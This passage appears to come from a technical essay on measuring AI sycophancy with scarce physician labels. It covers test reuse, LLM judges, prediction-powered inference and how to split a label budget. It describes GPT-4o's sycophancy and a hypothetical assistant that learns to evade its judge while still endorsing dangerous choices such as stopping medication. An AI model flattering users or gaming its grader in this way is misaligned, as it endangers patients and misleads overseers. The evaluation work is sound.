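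The table exaggerates the effect for versions of a single assistant, because they tend to fail on the same items. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions can require the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Picking the version with the lowest rate is still sensible, since a better version is more likely to have the lowest rate, but reporting that rate is a mistake. A developer can avoid this by choosing the version on one set of items and measuring its rate on another. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes repeating the split many times, so that scarce items can be used for both purposes, but not in the same split.

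Reusing a test can distort its results more when the developer bases each new version on the last result. Suppose the assistant does badly on the test's questions about blood thinners, so the developer adds training examples on that topic. The test result will improve, but the assistant may be just as sycophantic about insulin, which the test doesn't cover. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), after k versions and n test items the error can reach the order of √(k/n) if the developer adapts to the results, compared with √(log k/n) if all the versions were fixed in advance. Going from 10 versions to 1,000 multiplies the bound by 10 when the developer adapts, but by only 1.7 when the versions are fixed. Hiding the items does not remove the problem, because the developer is still responding to the scores.

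Buying a new test set for every step would prevent all this. Ten rounds of tuning would take about 3,000 labels to be 95% sure that every estimate was within 10 percentage points of the true value, according to the formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019). That is three times the whole budget in the worked example.

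In practice, the damage is usually much smaller than the theory allows. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and text classifiers and deliberately used the test data to choose their training settings. This inflated the scores, but in 20 of the 24 comparisons in their main analysis, the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. The ranking of the models barely changed. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes similar evidence from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Other researchers built new test sets for both and found little or no overfitting.

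A developer therefore doesn't have to throw away a physician test set after one use, but there are two reasons to be more careful than these results suggest. The first is that Fregonara and colleagues drew their training and test data from pools of 2,767 to 60,000 examples, and a developer paying $35 to $75 a label will have far fewer. The second is that a sycophancy test is likely to produce several scores, perhaps for different specialties or degrees of harm. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four benchmarks by submitting thousands of randomly built systems and using the feedback to combine them. When the feedback included scores on separate tasks, the combined system came first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. When it included only overall scores that set a new record, this happened in 49%. Ordinary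 developers don't behave like this, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises by accident, but each extra score gives a developer another way to fit the test.

Dwork and colleagues designed a way to limit what a developer can learn from held-out data. Software compares a model's results on the training and held-out data, and if they are close, the developer receives only confirmation of that. A developer could apply a simpler version to physician labels by using cheap tests for everyday tuning, running the physician test only on the few versions that might be released, and looking only at whether each one passed.

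### Which tests need an expert?

Many sycophancy tests are cheap because the right answer is already known. The developer asks a factual question, asks it again with the user asserting a wrong answer, and counts how often a correct reply becomes incorrect. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) let the model answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and tracked changes from correct to uncertain separately because a method meant to reduce sycophancy might only have taught the model to hedge.

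Asking the question first without the user's opinion is important, because a model that agrees with a false claim may not know it is false. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) kept only facts that a model had already judged correctly.

Other tests need neither an answer key nor an expert. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) gave models a profile of a user with a stated opinion, followed by a multiple-choice question on the same subject, and counted a reply as sycophantic if it matched the user's opinion. This measure is crude because a model may have given the same answer without the profile. The political questions came with 159 liberal profiles and 141 conservative ones, so a model that always gave the liberal answer would be counted as sycophantic 53% of the time. Asking each question with both a liberal and a conservative profile would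 show whether the user's opinion changes the model's answer.

Cheap tests can still mislead when they are carelessly worded. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined SycEval, a benchmark that compares objections made before the model answers with objections made afterwards. In the milder objections, only the early version named an alternative answer. Naming one in the later version too made models follow the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often, and in three of five comparisons it reversed the apparent effect of timing. Gupta and colleagues also sampled 20 replies to each question. If a model follows the user 20% of the time, its most likely reply is still one that does not, so a test that scores only that reply will detect no sycophancy.

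None of these repairs requires a physician, and a developer can run such tests on every version. But the tests don't cover the patient who wants to stop her blood-pressure tablets. An answer key can show whether ibuprofen raises blood pressure, but whether a reply gave this patient sound advice depends on her history, what the reply left out and how firmly it warned her. Similarly, if a tenant says she is withholding rent until the landlord fixes the boiler, the right answer depends on her lease and local law.

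Personal advice has no answer key either, and it accounted for most of the GPT-4o failures that OpenAI listed. Who counts as an expert is also less obvious. A clinician has no special authority on whether someone should forgive her sister, but does have some when the user may be in a mental health crisis. OpenAI later worked with more than 170 mental health experts on such conversations.

Expert evaluation labels are most useful on cases that have no answer key, where an LLM judge is likely to make the same mistakes as the assistant and bad advice could do serious harm. In a hypothetical example, an LLM judge and a panel of physicians both find sycophancy in 30% of an assistant's replies about medication. After the developer trains the assistant against the judge, the judge finds sycophancy in 5% of replies, but the physicians find it in 22%. The assistant no longer congratulates patients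 on stopping their tablets, but it now says it respects their decision and doesn't mention the danger. Ten thousand more verdicts from the judge would only confirm the 5%. Even a modest number of physician labels would reveal the gap, and the developer could use them to correct the judge's figure.

An expert label can be worth more in a test than in training. AI labels can replace many expert labels in training, and the harm from their errors depends on how often they occur. But if the AI that produced the labels also grades the trained model, the developer cannot see those errors.

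### Fixed items or open-ended testing?

In open-ended testing, experts talk to the assistant however they like and report what they find. A physician might pretend to be the patient with the tablets, accept the assistant's first warning, and then say that her readings have been perfect and she feels wonderful. If the assistant gives way on the fourth message, a test made of single questions would miss it. Fixed test items can also miss problems that depend on a particular user's history. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, and Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argues that it is almost impossible to create test users who cover everything such features can do.

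With fixed items, the developer can put the same 200 questions to this month's version and last month's and find out whether sycophancy rose. Open-ended testers have different conversations each time and notice different things. OpenAI's testers were experienced model designers, well placed to notice a change in tone, but they were not physicians and could easily have missed confident, polite advice that was wrong for the patient.

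Developers can ignore either kind of evidence. They can run a fixed test without making it a condition of release. Before the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. Developers can also overlook one bad result among many good ones. Lambert estimates that a release like that one involves hundreds of separate signals.

An expert's impression is even easier to dismiss, because it comes without a number. Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B tests over the vibe checks. Lambert is more sympathetic, pointing out that new models often seem odd in ways that testers struggle to pin down, and that AI researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. A company that held back every model that made a tester uneasy would hold back many good ones.

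Experts' impressions are harder to dismiss if the developer collects them blind. Suppose experts hold 20 conversations with the old and new versions side by side, without knowing which is which, and say which one flattered them more. If they pick the new version 15 times, the difference is probably real, since a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. The developer can then turn the conversations that worried the experts into fixed test items, to check whether the problems found in open-ended testing come back in the next release.

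### Does measuring sycophancy reduce it?

Someone could reasonably object that using expert labels for evaluation does not make an assistant less sycophantic. If an assistant agrees with half of its mistaken users, it will still do so after physicians have measured it, whereas the same labels could have been used to correct the reward model.

The objection is right if the developer would release the assistant whatever the physicians found, because then their labels are wasted. To avoid this, the developer should write down before the test what result would stop the release, such as a higher rate of sycophancy than the current version has. A written limit is much harder to explain away once the results are in.

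Expert labels can prevent more harm in a test that can stop a release than in training. A few hundred more training labels might make an assistant slightly less sycophantic, but a failed test can keep a much worse version from reaching any user. This depends on how likely a bad version is, and the earlier sections give reasons to expect some. Small sets of human examples made one model much worse at summarising, and a penalty for sycophancy can make an assistant disagree with patients who are right. A developer who tries either method needs to know whether it helped.

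Measuring sycophancy can also show which change raised or lowered it. OpenAI tested its changes to GPT-4o individually, but not for sycophancy. With a sycophancy test, it could have compared versions with and without the thumbs-up signal, then tested the combined changes, which it believes caused the problem. In the worked example, the developer could test the same way whether reweighting the lay labels had helped as much as the physicians' corrections. If it had, the physicians could spend less time on corrections in the next round.

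Still, a developer can learn that a model is sycophantic and have nothing better to release. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back only as far as the March version of GPT-4o because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. With a sycophancy test, OpenAI would have known how much sycophancy it was accepting for those gains, though it would still have had no better model that week.

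## How many held-out labels does it take to measure sycophancy?

Suppose the developer's corrections have worked, and the assistant now endorses the mistake in 10% of its replies to mistaken users. The developer can't see that figure and has to estimate it from a sample. Physicians judge n replies chosen at random from those to mistaken users, and the share they call sycophantic is the estimate. Its standard error, which is roughly how far such an estimate tends to fall from the true rate, θ, is

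standard error = √(θ(1 − θ) / n)

In about 95% of samples, the measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. With a true rate of 10% and 200 labels, one standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points, so the margin of error is 4.2 points. The physicians would usually report a rate between 6% and 14%. If the developer used all 1,000 labels here, the margin would be 1.9 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels.

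The 200 labels cost $7,000 to $15,000, and whether they are enough depends on the decision. They are more than enough to show that the assistant no longer agrees with half of its mistaken users, but too few to show whether that rate is within a limit of 8%.

### Telling two versions apart

A release rule usually compares two rates, for example by stopping a new version that is more sycophantic than the current one. That takes more labels, because both rates are uncertain. If physicians judge separate random samples from each version, the standard formula is

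labels per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [θ₁(1 − θ₁) + θ₂(1 − θ₂)] / (θ₁ − θ₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the two versions are equally sycophantic. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power). For rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 labels per version. The comparison would use more than 860 of the developer's 1,000 labels.

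| True rates | Labels per version | Cost for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 20% | 36 | $2,500–$5,400 |
| 20% and 10% | 196 | $13,700–$29,400 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 | $30,200–$64,800 |
| 10% and 8% | 3,210 | $225,000–$482,000 |

Physicians can confirm a large improvement with few labels, but this label budget is too small to detect a change of two percentage points. With 200 labels per version, the test would miss a difference between sycophancy rates of 5% and 10% about half the time. A release rule that blocked only significantly worse versions would therefore let through a version with twice the sycophancy about half the time.

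Using the same prompts for both versions can halve the number of labels needed. Versions of one assistant tend to fail on the same prompts, and those shared failures cancel out in a comparison. Let b be the share of prompts on which only the old version is sycophantic, and c the share on which only the new one is. The term in square brackets then becomes b + c − (b − c)². If the versions fail independently, this is still 0.1375, and the developer needs as many labels as before. But if both versions fail on the same 4% of prompts, b is 6% (10% − 4%), c is 1% (5% − 4%), and the term falls to 0.0675. The developer then needs about 210 prompts, or 420 labels for the two versions together. A physician who labels both replies to a prompt also has to understand the patient's case only once.

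Evaluators may need even fewer labels if they skip prompts on which the two versions give the same advice. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studied comparisons between classifiers that give yes-or-no answers, where items on which both classifiers agree don't affect which one comes out ahead. An LLM judge could similarly set aside the prompts on which both versions recommend the same thing. If the advice differed on 30% of the 210 prompts, physicians would have only 63 pairs to read. However, the judge might treat two replies as equivalent when one has left out the danger of stopping the tablets. This method also measures only the difference between the versions, since physicians never see the prompts on which both were sycophantic in the same way.

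### Combining a few experts with a cheap judge

At a cent per verdict, an LLM judge can score 10,000 replies for about $100, but its mistakes may not cancel out. Prediction-powered inference uses a few expert labels to measure the judge's average error and removes that error from the result. It leaves the judge's instructions unchanged, whereas recalibration for training changes the scores themselves.

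Take a judge with a sensitivity of 80%, which means that it flags 80% of sycophantic replies, and a specificity of 95%, which means that it passes 95% of sound ones. The method works as follows:

1. The judge scores 10,000 random replies. With a true rate of 10%, it flags 12.5% of them.
2. Physicians and the judge both score another 200 random replies. The physicians find 20 sycophantic ones. The judge flags 16 of those and 9 of the 180 sound ones, or 25 in total.
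3. The judge has flagged 5 too many out of 200, so its average error is +2.5 points.
4. The developer subtracts 2.5 points from 12.5% and reports 10%.

These counts are averages, and a real sample would vary around them. Without the correction, the developer would report 12.5% with a margin of 0.6 points, a range that looks precise but excludes the true rate.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the estimator and its variance. If a verdict of sycophantic counts as 1 and a verdict of sound as 0, then

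estimate = judge's rate on N replies − (1/n) × Σ (judge's verdict − expert's verdict)

variance = f(1 − f)/N + [(1 − θ)(1 − specificity) + θ(1 − sensitivity) − (f − θ)²]/n

Here N is the number of replies that only the judge scores, n is the number that experts also label, and f is the share of replies that the judge flags. The first term is the sampling error of the judge's rate, and it is close to zero when N is large. The term in square brackets is the variance of the judge's error. It equals the share of replies the judge gets wrong minus the square of its average error.

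For the judge above, the variance is

0.125 × 0.875 / 10,000 + (0.065 − 0.025²) / 200 = 0.000333

With 200 labels and no judge, the variance is 0.09 / 200, or 0.00045, which is 1.35 times the variance with the judge. Adding the judge therefore makes 200 labels as precise as about 270 and cuts the margin of error from 4.2 points to 3.6. The extra 70 labels would have cost $2,450 to $5,250, so the judge is still worth its $100.

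A better judge changes the result completely. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, the judge flags 10.4% of replies and gets 1.4% of them wrong, so the variance is

0.104 × 0.896 / 10,000 + (0.014 − 0.004²) / 200 = 0.0000792

The 200 labels now measure sycophancy as precisely as 1,136 labels would without a judge, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. This is more precise than using the developer's whole budget of 1,000 labels alone, and the physicians' fees come to at most $15,000.

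Chen and colleagues also describe a tuned version, which multiplies the judge's contribution by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how informative its verdicts are. They show that for yes-or-no verdicts in large samples, no standard estimator of this kind has a smaller variance. With ideal tuning, the 200 labels would be worth 366 with the first judge and 1,225 with the second. Tuning helps the weaker judge more because the plain method gives every judge's verdicts full weight.

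### What happens with very few labels

The figure of 1,136 is right only if 200 labels are enough to learn how often the judge is wrong. A judge that errs on 1.4% of replies makes about three mistakes in a sample of 200, and has a 6% chance of making none. If it makes none, the developer would calculate a margin of well under a point and believe the result was far more precise than it is. When the judge seems nearly perfect on a small sample, it is safer to assume that it makes a few mistakes the sample missed.

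*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) used even fewer labels to evaluate Amazon's search ranking, combining 30 human-labelled queries with 60,000 judged by Claude 3 Sonnet. Adding Claude's verdicts reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human labels would have given on their own. The verdicts cost $946, but most were unnecessary, because 3,000 judged queries gave nearly the same standard error as 60,000. Beyond about 100 judged queries per human label, almost all the uncertainty came from the human labels. In a separate test, 100 human labels and 8,400 verdicts were enough to pick the best of three versions of a search system, and an experiment on real customers confirmed the choice. It is presumably easier to judge whether a search result is relevant than whether medical advice is sound, so a developer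 should not expect the same gain for sycophancy.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two answers users had preferred. They treated a random 10% of the votes as known, or about 41 to 49 votes for each pair of models. The uncorrected judge's 90% intervals sometimes missed the true rate in all 1,000 repetitions. The tuned method's intervals contained it about as often as they should have, but they were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. By the standard formula, the known votes alone would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges therefore seem to have been too weak to improve precision, and a developer could have ignored them.

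### Why can a judge save so little?

The first judge in the worked example agrees with the physicians on 93.5% of replies, but this doesn't show that it could replace most of them. Only 10% of replies are sycophantic, so a judge that passed every reply would agree with the physicians 90% of the time.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a limit on how far a judge's verdicts can stretch expert labels. If the judge's rate of agreement with the experts is no higher than the evaluated model's own score, no unbiased correction based on random samples can make the expert labels worth more than twice their number, however many verdicts the developer buys. The best possible multiplier is 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', and ρ² is at most one half under this condition.

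Here the assistant's score is 90%, the share of its replies that are not sycophantic. Both judges agree with the physicians more often than that, so the limit of two does not apply to them. For such judges, Dorner and colleagues show that the multiplier is at most 2/ε, where ε is the judge's error rate divided by the evaluated model's. The first judge is wrong about 6.5% of replies and the assistant is sycophantic in 10%, so ε is 0.65 and the limit is about 3. The limit for the second judge is about 14. The multipliers with tuning were 1.8 and 6.1, well below those limits.

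As a developer reduces sycophancy, the same judge becomes less useful, because its mistakes start to outnumber the assistant's sycophantic responses.

| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | True rate | Rate the judge reports | Value of 200 labels, plain method | Value of 200 labels, ideal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 95% | 10% | 12.5% | 270 | 366 |
| 80% and 95% | 2% | 6.5% | 75 | 243 |
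| 95% and 99% | 10% | 10.4% | 1,136 | 1,225 |
| 95% and 99% | 2% | 2.9% | 347 | 509 |

At a true rate of 2%, the plain method with the weaker judge does worse than using the labels alone, making 200 labels worth only 75. Tuning prevents this by giving the judge less influence. The figures in the 2% rows are still rough, because 200 labels would contain only about four sycophantic replies.

In Dorner and colleagues' tests, the multiplier stayed below two in almost every case. They used leading models of the time to judge answers on MMLU, and GPT-4 in place of experts on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. The only clear exception was when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They list several ways around the limit, and one may apply to sycophancy, where the judge's task can be much easier than the assistant's. The assistant has to resist a user who wants agreement, while Bhattacharjee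 and colleagues' judge only had to check the user's claim and the reply, and it matched experts 93% of the time. But if that judge were wrong about 7% of an assistant's replies and the assistant were sycophantic in 10% of them, the multiplier still could not exceed 2.9.

The judge helps least after training has taught the assistant to avoid its criticism. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a judge finds sycophancy in 5% of replies and physicians find it in 22%. If the judge raises no false alarms, prediction-powered inference corrects the estimate to 22%, but 200 physician labels combined with the judge's labels give only as much precision as about 240 physician labels alone.

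### Can the developer reuse a judge's error rates?

Prediction-powered inference needs expert labels on replies like the ones it measures. Suppose a developer has physicians' labels only on an old version that was sycophantic 30% of the time. The first judge would have flagged 27.5% of its replies, an error of −2.5 points. If the developer applies that correction to a new version with a true rate of 10%, the judge's estimate rises from 12.5% to 15%, further from the truth. The judge still misses the same share of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags the same share of the others, but the new version has fewer sycophantic replies to miss and more of the others to flag.

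An older correction from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, avoids this problem by using the judge's sensitivity and specificity directly:

estimate = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the new version, this gives (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75, which is the correct 10%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this estimator because it remains valid when the true rate changes. They also propose a rule for dividing the expert labels between the two types of reply. The developer starts with a pilot of about 10 sycophantic and 10 sound replies, estimates the judge's error rates, and then aims for

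sound replies / sycophantic replies = (1/f − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

For the first judge, the ratio is 7 × 0.5, or 3.5, so 200 labels should cover about 156 sound replies and 44 sycophantic ones. A random sample would contain 180 and 20. Lee and colleagues found that their rule gave shorter confidence intervals than an equal split.

But nobody knows which replies are sycophantic until a physician has judged them. If 10% are sycophantic, finding 44 of them would take about 440 random labels, and even the pilot would take about 100. The developer could write sycophantic replies on purpose, but a judge may catch those more easily than the assistant's own. The recommended split is also only slightly better than a random sample, making the 200 labels worth 172 instead of 166. For this judge, both are worse than ignoring the judge and getting the full value of the 200 labels.

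That isn't unusual. At a true rate of 10%, this estimator beats expert labels alone only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both above about 93%, or if one is high enough to make up for a lower value of the other. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the estimator to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the estimator was also noticeably biased with only 20 expert labels, and with a weak judge its intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the tuned method.

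The estimator's main attraction is that a developer could measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every version. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same error rates for two models introduces a bias if the judge's J, defined as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, differs between them. J is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. The correction divides by J, so a small J makes the bias larger.

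Sycophancy training could easily cause such a difference. Suppose the old version is sycophantic in 8% of replies and the judge catches 80% of them. The new version is sycophantic in 10%, but the judge catches only 40% of these because they express respect for the patient's decision instead of praising it. Using the old error rates, the developer would estimate 8% for the old version and 4.7% for the new one, a fall of about 40%, when sycophancy had actually risen by a quarter.

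Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data when he compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On the mathematics questions, the judges performed fairly similarly for the two models. On the biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and the other had 0.18 and 0.53. Using the same error rates for both models made one comparison confidently favour the wrong model. Both judges in the worked example are much better, with a J of 0.75 and 0.94, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

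His advice is to estimate J separately for each model, with a confidence interval, before sharing any error rates between models. This requires expert labels on every version, which uses up much of the saving in labels. The check is also weak at the sample sizes a developer can afford. With 20 sycophantic replies, the margin of error on a sensitivity of 80% is about 18 points, so the check could miss a substantial fall. Prediction-powered inference with fresh labels on each version is the safer choice for sycophancy.

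A judge's error rates can also vary within one version. It may catch sycophancy about well-known drugs but miss it in questions about rare conditions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes including the judge's error rates in the estimate and letting them differ between groups of outputs. Each group then needs enough labels of its own, and 200 physician labels are enough for two or three groups at most.

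### What if physicians see only the difficult replies?

About 180 of the replies in a random sample of 200 will be sound, so physicians would find more errors for training if the developer sent them more of the difficult cases. But the error rate among those replies would be a biased estimate of the overall rate unless the developer corrected for how they were chosen.

Suppose the first judge has flagged 1,250 of 10,000 replies. Of these, 800 are sycophantic, as are 200 of the 8,750 it passed, so the true rate is 10%. If physicians read 100 replies from each group, they will find about 64 sycophantic replies among the flagged ones and 2 among the rest. That is 33% of the sample, more than three times the true rate.

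The remedy is to weight each label by the inverse of its selection probability:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ (expert's verdict / probability of selecting that reply)

Each flagged reply had a 100 in 1,250 chance of being sampled, so each one sampled represents 12.5 replies. Each of the others had a 100 in 8,750 chance, so each one sampled represents 87.5. The estimate is 64 × 12.5 plus about 2.3 × 87.5, or about 1,000 sycophantic replies in 10,000 (10%).

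With the right weights, choosing more of the difficult replies makes the estimate more precise. These 200 labels, divided equally between flagged replies and the others, are worth about 425 random ones, compared with 366 for the tuned method on a random sample. Reading 63 flagged replies and 137 others would be slightly better, making the labels worth about 480, because a missed case in the larger group has a large effect on the total. Dorner and colleagues' limit applies to random samples, and they mention stratified sampling like this as a way to do somewhat better. Chen and colleagues give a formula that combines these weights with a judge's predictions, so a developer can use both methods.

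Weighting does not make every sample reliable. If physicians read 190 flagged replies and 10 of the others, each of the 10 represents 875 replies. Usually none of the 10 will be sycophantic and the estimate will be about 8%, but a single sycophantic reply among them will raise it to nearly 17%. If physicians read only flagged replies, no weight can account for the sycophancy that the judge missed, because those replies could never be sampled. Every reply needs some chance of selection, and the developer has to record that chance when drawing the sample.

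Often there is no such record, for example when a physician has collected the cases that worried her most. Those cases are still useful as a stress test for comparing versions of an assistant, but the share of them that an assistant fails is not its rate of sycophancy.

### One physician per reply or three?

Although physicians often disagree, getting three opinions on each reply is wasteful when the goal is to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate. Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, it is best to collect one label per item and label as many items as possible. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of smaller budgets and error rates and found no exceptions.

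In a rough version of their argument, wrong labels shrink the measured gap between the two classifiers. If each expert is right with probability q, replacing single labels with the majority of three enlarges that gap by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as many items reduces the noise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so labeling more items is always better than collecting three labels per item.

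In the sycophancy example, suppose each physician mislabels about 5% of sycophantic replies and 5% of the others. True rates of 10% and 5% then appear as 14% and 9.5%, and the developer needs about 800 replies per version, each labeled once, instead of the 430 needed with error-free labels. Taking the majority of three physicians' labels reduces that to about 480 replies but raises the number of labels from about 800 to 1,435.

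Dorner and Hardt list three exceptions that could all matter here. One is that the developer may want the rate itself, not just a ranking. With one label per reply, an assistant whose true rate is 10% would be measured at 14%, and labelling more replies this way would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Taking the majority of three labels per reply would give 10.6%. Most of the error comes from sound replies mislabelled as sycophantic, because sound replies are nine times as common as sycophantic ones.

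Another exception is when new items take a long time to produce. The assistant can generate a reply almost instantly, but a carefully written medical case can take an hour of physicians' time, the amount planned for *JHealthBench-L*. In Lyu and colleagues' study, any two physicians agreed about 70% of the time, as expected if each matched the correct verdict 82% of the time. At that accuracy, the same rough argument favours three labels per case once a new case takes about twice as much physician time as a label. A careful label takes 18 to 30 minutes, so an hour-long case takes two to three times as much, and a developer who commissions new cases could reasonably collect three labels on each. If physicians are right 95% of the time, a case would have to take about nine times as long as a label to justify three labels.

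The third exception is when mistakes favour the worse version, for instance because its polite omissions mislead physicians more easily. A majority vote can help if most physicians notice the omissions, but it makes matters worse if most do not. The lay raters in the worked example pick the correcting answer 40% of the time, and a majority of three such raters would pick it only 35% of the time.

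A developer who wants majority verdicts can bring in a third physician only when the first two disagree, as in the *ProMedical* project. This gives the same verdicts as having three physicians judge every reply, and at 70% agreement it takes an average of 2.3 labels per reply instead of 3. Having one physician judge every reply and a panel rejudge a small random subset takes even fewer labels. The developer can then estimate the average error of the single labels and subtract it from their average. This is prediction-powered inference, with the single physician replacing the LLM judge and the panel replacing the expert.

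## How should one fixed budget be split?

A physician label that measures sycophancy is one the developer can't use to reduce it. Suppose the developer has N labels and uses T for training, C for correcting the reward model and E for evaluation, with T + C + E no more than N. It trains a new version, tests it, and then either releases it or keeps the current one. The best split minimises

expected harm = P(release) × average harm of the versions it releases + P(no release) × harm of the current version

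In the examples below, harm is the percentage of replies to mistaken users that are sycophantic. The T and C labels make the new version less sycophantic, and the E labels help the developer decide whether to release it. The developer can make the wrong decision by releasing a version worse than the current one or by holding back a better one.

### How much is one more label worth?

The developer should move a label from evaluation to training if one more training label would prevent more harm than the last evaluation label did. It should keep moving labels until the last one in every use prevents the same amount of harm. This rule of equal marginal value works when each use has diminishing returns.

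Additional labels can quickly become less useful for one purpose while remaining useful for another. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) replaced other researchers' task-specific classifiers with a ready-made model. On five tasks where the ready-made model did worse, calibrating its outputs closed a median 23% of the gap. Also rewriting the questions in its prompt closed 72%, using 876 to 1,500 labels in all. Once the questions were settled, calibration improved little after about the first 100 labels.

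Evaluation can be an exception to the rule, because its first labels may be worth nothing. Suppose the developer will release a version only if it is 95% confident that the sycophancy rate is below 10%. With 28 labels, even a perfect result would not meet that condition, because a version with a true rate of 10% has a 5.2% chance of producing 28 replies in a row without sycophancy. A test that small would block every version, wasting the labels used to improve it. A version with a true rate of 5% would pass 23% of the time with 29 labels, 44% with 100 and about 80% with 200.

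Under a lenient release rule, a small test has the opposite problem, because no result would stop the release. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) gives a small example of labels that changed no decision. It used some scarce, reliable labels to choose how to filter the data for a method that outputs a set of possible answers likely to include the right one. The procedure always chose not to filter, because no alternative passed its check.

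A developer who moves one label at a time from training to evaluation may therefore see no benefit and give up too early. The developer has to compare the best split that includes a test large enough to matter with the best split that has no test.

### The closest direct test

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) examined how a hospital should use a limited number of labels to decide which of a model's answers to accept without review. The model answered questions about medical images, such as X-rays and pathology slides. A probe of its internal activations gave each answer a confidence score, and the hospital would accept answers that scored above a threshold.

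The researchers could use the labels to retrain the probe on medical questions, since they had originally trained it on everyday photographs, or to set the threshold. For the threshold, they looked for the lowest value at which they could be 95% confident that no more than 20% of accepted answers were wrong. Certified coverage is the share of new answers accepted at this threshold, or zero if no threshold meets that standard. The table shows results for one type of probe on SLAKE, a set of questions about scans and X-rays.

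| Model | Labelled questions | All labels set the threshold | Half retrain the probe, half set the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models together | 1,000 | 6.8% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 500 | 48.7% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 1,000 | 54.1% | 64.9% |

For the five models together, the original probe predicted poorly which answers were right, so retraining it was well worth half the labels. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the original probe already predicted this well. Splitting 500 labels evenly left only 250 to set the threshold, which was usually too few to certify anything. With 1,000 labels, this model did better with the split than without it.

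The threshold needs so many labels because the researchers tested 100 candidate thresholds at once and had to guard against one passing by luck. By their formula for a single model, even a threshold with no errors needs 39 accepted answers to pass. At a stricter tolerance of 5%, it would need 168, and no threshold in the study passed.

Uneven splits helped most when labels were scarce. With 500 labels in total for the five models, spending a quarter of them on the probe certified 14.5% of answers on average and succeeded in four of five random draws, while the even split certified 9.8% and succeeded in two. With 1,000 labels, the even split did best, but every split tested certified between 26.9% and 37.6%, so retraining the probe at all mattered more than the exact share.

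The study concerns medical image questions, not sycophancy, and it did not train the models that answered them. GPT-5-mini labelled which answers were correct. It agreed with a non-expert annotator on 96.5% of a sample, but no clinician checked its labels. Many test questions also concerned the same images as the labelled questions. When the researchers treated each image as one unit to allow for this, the even split's 37.6% fell to 30.6%, and setting the threshold alone certified nothing. The trade-off between improving a scorer and keeping enough labels to prove that it works carries over to sycophancy, but the percentages do not.

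### How many labels should go to improving the judge?

A similar choice arises within the evaluation budget. The developer can use some labels to improve an LLM judge and the rest to correct the judge's estimate by prediction-powered inference. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, work out the best division. If s of n labels improve the judge, they choose s to minimise

(a × s^(−α) + b) / (n − s)

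The numerator is the variance of the judge's remaining error. It falls towards a floor of b as s grows, quickly at first and then slowly. The denominator is the number of labels left to correct the estimate.

They tested the formula by estimating the average rating of a large set of wines from critics' written reviews. With 10,000 labels, the formula gave 10.3% as the best share for training the model, and anything from 5% to 20% did nearly as well. With their fitted values (a = 11.06, α = 0.318, b = 2.17), the formula assigns 140 of 1,000 labels to training. Using 50 or 300 instead would raise the estimate's variance by less than 10%, but an even split would raise it by 43%.

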